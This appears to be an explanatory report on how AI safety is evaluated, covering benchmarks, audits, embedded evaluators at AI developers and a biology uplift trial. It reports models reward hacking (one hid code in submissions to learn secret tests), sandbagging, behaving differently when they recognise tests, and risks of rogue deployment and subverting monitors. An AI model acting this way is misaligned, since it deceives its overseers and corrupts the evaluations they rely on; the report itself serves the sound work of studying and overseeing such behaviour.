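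Broken tasks distort the scores of strong models the most. Suppose 5 tasks in 100 are impossible. A weak model that fails 60 would still fail at least 55 if those tasks were fixed, so the flaw barely affects its score. A strong model that fails 7 may have failed only 2 fair tasks, but a reader who sees its score of 93 per cent will assume it can't do all 7. Later models can't score above 95 per cent, however capable they are.

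### Refusals and cheating

Refusals can distort a capability score. Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of the questions in a biology test and gets 60 per cent of the others right. It scores 42 per cent if refusals count as wrong answers. Leaving out the refused questions raises the score to 60 per cent, but this may still misstate the model's ability, because it probably refused the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest or the easiest. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a version with fewer guardrails. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version.

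A model reward hacks when it gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those successes.

GPT-5.6 Sol was worse. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

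| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

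### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It becomes a problem if the model then behaves differently. A model might hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which evaluators call sandbagging, or it might behave better than it would with real users.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5. It gave the model reason to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered nearly every question correctly. In 52 per cent of these samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without the threat. A model that suspects a test for sandbagging has a good reason to answer correctly, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would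 behave if it believed the threat.

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed and showed strong evaluation awareness. In May 2026, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had yet observed.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose improved its performance substantially, and telling it a wrong one made its performance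 worse. For example, a model that thinks it is being tested on persistence might ignore a warning it would otherwise follow.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an informal experiment, appears to conflict with this. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a trap task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt included a line about a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 and 53 per cent). The two studies may still agree, because the added line also said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", a strong hint about its purpose. Peralice calls the results tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used one obvious trap.

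Developers have begun to report how often their models recognise tests, but information on how this affects the results is harder to find. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The system card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how to adjust the other scores.

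Statistical checks may catch crude sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could detect a naive version from a model's pattern of answers. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong looks suspicious, for example, but a careful model could avoid that pattern by failing only the hard questions.

### When everyone gets full marks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its task suite as nearly saturated only weeks after METR had expanded it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On AISI's ranges, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex had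 already scored nearly perfectly on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, outperforming the human comparison group.

Saturation is a bigger problem for safety than for marketing because developers often use capability benchmarks to argue that a model is not yet dangerous. A low score on a fairly easy test supports that argument, but a perfect score doesn't show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test requires. Evaluators then have to build a harder test, which is expensive when the tasks are long. If five experts each spend 40 hours on one task at $100 an hour, the human comparison alone costs $20,000. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and used estimates for the others.

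### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. They combined each model's results on standard benchmarks into one capability score and found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores by making its model larger, then present ordinary progress as work on safety. In 2026, Cisco still cited this kind of correlation as a weakness of existing benchmarks.

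Later results suggest the problem is serious for some benchmarks and much smaller for others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the variation between models on their eight benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. If the benchmarks measured only capability, one factor should have been enough. Truthfulness probably rises with capability, since a model has to know the truth to tell it, but how strictly a model refuses is largely the developer's choice. FAR.AI's results also show that safeguards differ greatly among leading models, and GPT-5.6 Sol had both strong safeguards and the highest rate of cheating METR has detected.

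A safety benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful. If a more capable model gives fewer dangerous medical answers, its users are safer whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues' finding matters most when a company uses a score as evidence that its safety research is working, or when a funder has to decide which problems will remain as models become more capable. For those purposes, a safety score should come with a comparison of models that are about equally capable.

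### Benchmarks and external red teaming

A benchmark can only measure failures that its builders thought to check for. GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, and a benchmark of spoken prompts would have revealed this only if its builders had thought to compare the two voices. External red teamers noticed the imitation without looking for it, but OpenAI needed a test to find out how often it happened.

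Benchmarks also become outdated in a way that makes models look safer than they are. Once an attack is well known, companies train their models to resist it, and the score improves even if a new attack would work as well as the old one. Red teaming reports become outdated too, but a new team starts from the current system and can drop attacks that no longer work. Hiring a team again is expensive, which is the main reason to use a benchmark between red teaming campaigns, for example to check that a small update hasn't weakened the model's refusals.

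Benchmark scores and external red teaming may be most informative when they disagree. If a model's jailbreak score improves from one version to the next, but equally skilled external red teamers with the same access still break it in six hours, the developer has probably fixed the attacks in the benchmark without making the model much harder to attack.

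## Third-party assessments and audits of AI developers

If a developer gives them enough access, third-party assessors can look into questions that red teaming and benchmarks cannot answer: whether the developer ran its own tests well, what its models do inside the company before release, and whether its public risk report leaves out something important.

### Three forms of assessment

In November 2025, OpenAI described three forms of work with third-party assessors. The most familiar is independent evaluation, in which an outside organisation uses its own methods to assess a particular capability or risk. For GPT-5, outside organisations tested how well the model could work alone on long tasks, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, and whether it would deceive people or undermine their oversight. Some of this work used benchmarks, including METR's time horizon. OpenAI supplied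 early versions of the model and some of its own results. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, which let them spot sandbagging they might have missed from its final answers alone.

In a methodology review, assessors examine the developer's experiments instead of running their own. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their field and answer a structured survey, as the biology experts did when they rated how much a helpful-only model would help a novice.

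OpenAI separates expert probing from red teaming because the two have different aims. Red teamers stress-test particular safeguards in detail and produce data for building later evaluations. Expert probing helps the company judge what the model can help someone do. A virologist testing a helpful-only model has no safeguard to defeat, so a dangerous answer isn't a product failure. The important result is the virologist's rating of how much the model helps, and "little help to a novice" is as informative as "a great deal of help".

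OpenAI hasn't always drawn this line. In their 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues counted it as red teaming when scientists assessed how well the o1 models wrote protocols for biological experiments. Under the 2025 scheme, much of that work would probably count as expert probing. Someone comparing the company's reports from different years might therefore mistake a change of label for a decline in red teaming.

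None of the three forms is necessarily an audit. An independent evaluator may see no company records, and a methodology reviewer may have no standard to apply beyond good scientific practice.

### Checking the method instead of repeating the experiment

OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. An open-weight developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download it and train it further. The developer can't add a filter later or ban an account, and an attacker can train away the model's refusals. OpenAI therefore wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the models.

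The company wanted to know whether the models could reach "High" capability in fields such as biology or hacking. To find out, it played the attacker and trained the models further to bring out dangerous abilities, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. High is a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

Ordinary red teaming could not have answered this question, because an expert who questioned the model as OpenAI released it would have learned little about what it could do after hostile training. Repeating the training would have required infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the leading AI companies have. A smaller version of the training might have misled people, because failing to make the model dangerous on a small budget is weak evidence about what an attacker with a large budget could do.

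Over several weeks, OpenAI gave outside assessors records of the models' test runs and details of the fine-tuning, then collected their recommendations. The assessors found gaps that mattered for the decision, and OpenAI changed the final fine-tuning process in response. The company published the recommendations it adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the others.

This kind of review is good at catching weak experiments. For example, if the developer had trained the model on poor biological data, a reviewer could point out that a real attacker would use better data. Reviewers are less likely to catch misreporting, because they work from records that the company selects. The account of the gpt-oss review also comes from OpenAI itself. But the assessors got OpenAI to change the experiment before it was finished, whereas most outside evaluators can only comment on the result.

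### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues argue for a more systematic approach, which they call frontier AI auditing. An auditor would use non-public information to verify a leading developer's claims about safety and security. The auditor would also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

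These audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would look at the whole company because a model can do harm even if the public never uses it. A chatbot's filter, for example, offers no protection if someone steals the underlying model and runs it without the filter. A red team that tested only the chatbot could not detect poor security around the model.

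Audits also differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can judge | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of existing practice and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
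| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on company statements | Risks across the company as well as in a system | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect any significant deception by the company | The same range, with significant deception ruled out | Not yet feasible |

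The top level is hard to reach because an auditor who has read 10,000 safety records still can't easily tell whether the company withheld the most worrying one.

Depending on the audit's scope and level, the auditor might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training process, and the company's use of computing power and governance records. Companies have good reasons to keep much of this secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

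An audit can become outdated as quickly as a red teaming report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, if an auditor concludes that a filter screens every conversation and the company then launches a phone app without the filter, the conclusion should lapse that day. The proposal combines periodic deep reviews with extra reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between.

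The paper sets out a plan for such audits but does not test whether they reduce harm. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI developers and would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan. The paper points out that companies in other industries already let financial auditors and product testing laboratories see sensitive information. This is a good argument that secrecy need not prevent audits, but financial auditors can usually rely on standards that took decades to develop.

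### Safety claims and safety cases

An assessor needs a precise claim to test. "Our chatbot is safe" is too vague, because nobody could agree on what evidence would disprove it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a document on what it wants from outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, the lead author of the 2024 white paper. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports the document's two main definitions. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model's safety that evidence could support or disprove. It must state which risks and circumstances it covers, what it assumes and where it stops holding. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity well enough, and it must also state its uncertainties and the remaining risk.

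For a chatbot that might help someone make a pathogen, a very simple safety case could run as follows:

1. A filter screens every conversation in every version of the product.
2. The filter catches nearly all requests for dangerous help, including disguised ones.
3. The company bans people who keep trying before they find a way through.
4. A novice is therefore unlikely to get enough help to matter.

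Each claim needs different evidence. An auditor could check the first by inspecting how the company has set up its products. External and automated red teaming would test the second, and records of past bans would help with the third. Impact research would help establish how much assistance is "enough to matter". The argument depends on every claim. In 2025, AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let harmful material through without triggering any filter. A flaw like that would disprove the first claim, and the argument would then fail even if the filter in the second claim performed well in tests.

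OpenAI's document sets out four areas for assessors and seven principles for their work. As Constantin describes it, the first area is safety cases, from training to public release. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide this work by expertise. They would judge whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception, reward hacking or getting around restrictions.

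Assessors would also test the developer's safeguards. With "grey box" access, usually meaning partial knowledge of how a system works inside, they would check whether the safeguards resist jailbreaks and prevent uplift in hacking and biology. This is close to external red teaming, but the result would be evidence for or against one claim in a larger argument. OpenAI also wants authorised tests, under realistic conditions, of how AI agents interact with access controls and with sandboxes, the isolated environments that are supposed to contain them.

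OpenAI wants assessors to have enough access to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Delaying publication is reasonable for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but harder to justify for a finding that a company broke its own rules, because outsiders could not exploit it.

Six days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any leading developer continues a large run of reinforcement learning. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" but concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of AI capability. A developer training its most capable model yet has much less experience to rely on than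 an aircraft engineer, who can often assume that a part will behave like earlier parts of the same design.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are examples of work that a red team could not do. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials. METR agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several steps in Anthropic's argument weak.

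METR's main objection was that Anthropic's alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough to detect bad behaviour. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected there was more. It recommended closer study of evaluation awareness and of whether the model could disguise harmful reasoning.

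METR was asking whether a model that misbehaved could have passed Anthropic's tests, whereas a red team would have tried to make the model misbehave. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so its confidence was based partly on evidence that was unavailable before release.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the development of AI, a question even further from red teaming. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to find the problems in each one.

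A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

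METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was that Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

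Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that the true acceleration was smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would make benchmarks a worse guide to other companies' progress than to Anthropic's.

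METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If progress rose from one unit a year to two, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. An outsider could have estimated part of the acceleration from public benchmark scores, but separating AI's contribution from that of more staff or computing power would have been much harder without internal data.

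Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a plausible safety reason and also a good commercial one, and readers can't tell which mattered more. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

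More openness is possible, at least for some subjects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The main concern was a rogue deployment, in which an AI system runs inside a company without the company's permission or control. The redacted information was not important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Evidence about research methods is probably more valuable to competitors than evidence about how a company monitors its agents.

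METR's access at Anthropic also revealed a difference between two versions of the same report. The public version, released in August, said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

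The public wording may have been accurate, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had in private. No attack on a Claude model could have revealed this, because the problem was in how the company described its evidence.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review comes close to an audit because METR used non-public information to compare the company with a stated standard. However, Anthropic wrote that standard, so the review does not show whether the threshold was set at the right level.

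### The case for starting before the final version

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some of the worst risks, and gives three reasons.

A dangerous model could do harm inside the company before anyone outside has tested it, for example by starting a rogue deployment or interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company as much as on the model. A tester who has only the finished model can't check whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or how staff respond to a warning. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested, so a very good result may be misleading. Access to training records and earlier versions gives assessors other evidence to compare with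 that result.

Apollo Research cites a recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants to do the work it recommends. But the case supports the argument, because a test can't prevent an incident that happens before the test begins.

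Early assessment can't replace tests of the finished product, which may have new abilities and different safeguards. External red teamers who attack the product just before or after release are still best placed to find out what a user can make it do.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the idea of a safety claim to the whole of development. It focuses on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo argues that developers must be able to make four claims with confidence:

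1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the second claim involves red teaming. The others depend on training data, records of internal use and tests of the company's monitors. The fourth claim also affects how far the third can be trusted, because a company with poor monitors may find no attempts even if there were some.

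### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and have access to some of its internal systems and staff. In September 2026 leaders of the largest AI companies called for more careful pacing of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access". By then METR's staff had been working at Anthropic for a month.

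OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table describes their assignments at OpenAI.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer and whether OpenAI would notice | The company has to approve contact with its staff |
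| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

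Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the plan for six people to work at OpenAI for four months, or about two person-years if all six work full time. Apollo would assess the four claims about subversion and publish two reports. OpenAI could redact confidential information but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Apollo could publish what it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

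METR would have more freedom within a narrower subject. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR would set its own priorities within the training run and could sample versions of the model, records of its behaviour and reports from the company's monitors. It would look in particular for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors had missed. The two organisations had also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitors, which METR had stress-tested in an earlier exercise. Such an exercise is red teaming aimed at a company's internal defences instead of its product.

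Transluce's pilot is shorter, lasting six weeks from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit has access to a handful of models and their unedited chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many records of earlier training and test runs, and documents from safety cases. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

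OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it covers computing costs but pays no fee. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which has formal oversight of the company, will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, including results the public can't see. If the pilot goes well, Transluce expects to begin a broader assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire's assignment is the least like an audit. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a developer fix problems is different from judging its claims for outsiders. Goodfire does, however, plan to publish some of what it learns.

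### The dispute over access

Critics soon objected that OpenAI had offered much less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to staff helps assessors find what they have overlooked. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

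This restriction could matter a great deal, because an employee who thinks a safety test was rushed may not want to say so with the company present. Company messages might also contain concerns that nobody put in a formal report. But Slack at an AI company probably contains many trade secrets and private conversations unrelated to safety, so some restriction is reasonable.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Ahmad described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Both descriptions can be true, since access can be deeper than outside testers have had before and still fall well short of an employee's. Transluce, which accepted the terms, wrote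 that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

The dispute sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access OpenAI was offering was less than even its November announcement had described, and too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it had agreed to examine.

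Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It accepted them anyway, which suggests it considered partial access better than none or expected to get more later.

Narrow access weakens an assessment like Apollo's more than it weakens a red teaming campaign. A red team that can test only one feature can still prove that the feature is unsafe, but an assessor trying to confirm that a model never attempted subversion has to see nearly all the relevant records. If a model made one attempt during internal use, and Apollo could examine a tenth of the records and recognised 90 per cent of the attempts in them, it would have a 9 per cent chance of finding the attempt. With five attempts scattered at random through the records, its chance of finding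 at least one would still be only 38 per cent.

If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could help determine whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but it would have very little basis for judging whether OpenAI's models had ever attempted subversion while the company's staff were using them. Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks on 5 December.

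## Research on what AI does to people and society

Red teaming, benchmarks and most audits examine what an AI system can produce and how well its developer controls it. Impact research studies the people who use the system, because whether anyone is harmed also depends on them. For example, a chatbot may correctly explain a laboratory method that no novice can follow, or it may send friendly messages that seem harmless but leave a lonely user more isolated. A red team would probably report the explanation as a failure and find nothing wrong with the messages.

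### Three layers of evaluation

This distinction owes much to *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), which divides evaluation into three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators test the AI system and its parts, such as its filters and training data. At the human interaction layer, they study what happens to people who use the system. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

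Misinformation involves the AI system, its readers and society as a whole. A capability test can show that a system often makes false statements. Whether readers believe them depends on who the readers are and how the product labels its output. Any loss of public trust depends partly on fact-checking institutions.

Weidinger and colleagues mention an AI-generated image that led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon, after which the US stock market briefly fell. A red teamer who got an image generator to draw smoke beside a large building might not have thought the picture worth reporting. The Pentagon image caused harm because people shared it, newsrooms believed it and traders reacted to the news.

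Red teaming belongs mostly to the capability layer, but the layers overlap. Testers who record how hard it was to get a harmful answer also learn something about how easily people could misuse the system. When Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of in October 2023, they found few at the other two layers. That count is now old, but studies of people still take much longer than benchmarks.

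### What each kind of study can show

Impact researchers use five main designs. The table applies them to the question of whether companion chatbots make people lonelier.

| Design | What researchers do | What they can conclude | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Decide by chance who uses a chatbot, then compare loneliness | Whether the chatbot caused a difference | The setting may be artificial and the groups small |
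| Observational study | Follow people who chose for themselves whether to use one | Whether use and loneliness change together | Users may have differed from other people at the start |
| Survey | Ask many people about their use and their feelings | How common each is, and whether they go together | A single survey can't show which came first |
| Analysis of real conversations | Read or classify what users and chatbots wrote | What people ask for and what they receive | The record ends when the conversation does |
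| Incident records | Collect reported cases of harm | That a kind of harm has occurred | Nobody counts the uses that went well |

Randomisation makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, but it can still go wrong. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several problems common in trials of AI: people in the comparison group may secretly use AI, participants may pass advice between groups, and a company may update its model halfway through.

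### Calculating uplift

When each person in a trial either succeeds or fails, uplift is simple to calculate:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND counts any gain in human performance, while AISI focuses on help for people who want to do harm. OpenAI has used the term for improvements from one model to the next, which needn't involve people.

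Some studies report a ratio instead of a difference. A rise from 1 to 4 per cent and a rise from 20 to 80 per cent are both fourfold, but the first is an uplift of 3 percentage points and the second is an uplift of 60.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* measured uplift in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

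The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks, which together model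 the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points. To see how much chance could have affected this figure, a reader can calculate a standard error from the two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the group sizes, *n*₁ and *n*₂:

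standard error = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

This gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from −8.8 to +6.1 points. The formula is rough when so few people succeed, but a method better suited to small numbers gives a similar range, about −10 to +7. The trial is therefore compatible with AI either hindering people or nearly doubling their success rate.

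The same formula gives these intervals for the main outcome and for cell culture, the task where AI seemed to help most:

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Uplift in percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | −1.4 | −8.8 to +6.1 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | +13.6 | −1.7 to +28.8 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | +17.2 | +1.8 to +32.6 |

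Only the last interval excludes zero, and it is the least trustworthy of the three. The analysis behind it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and having access to AI may have affected who stayed. The researchers also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which raises the chance that one of them looks significant by luck.

Still, most of the secondary results favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, and a very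 large effect on this kind of task is unlikely.

Specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had expected a much larger uplift than the trial found. They forecast success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, a difference of 15 points. Expert probing may be prone to the same error, because biologists make much the same judgement as the forecasters, usually without trial results to check it against. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the respondents' estimates of biological risk became noticeably closer after they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

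### Why high test scores did not carry over

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The two results are compatible, because a novice in the lab also has to notice the problem, describe it well, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand.

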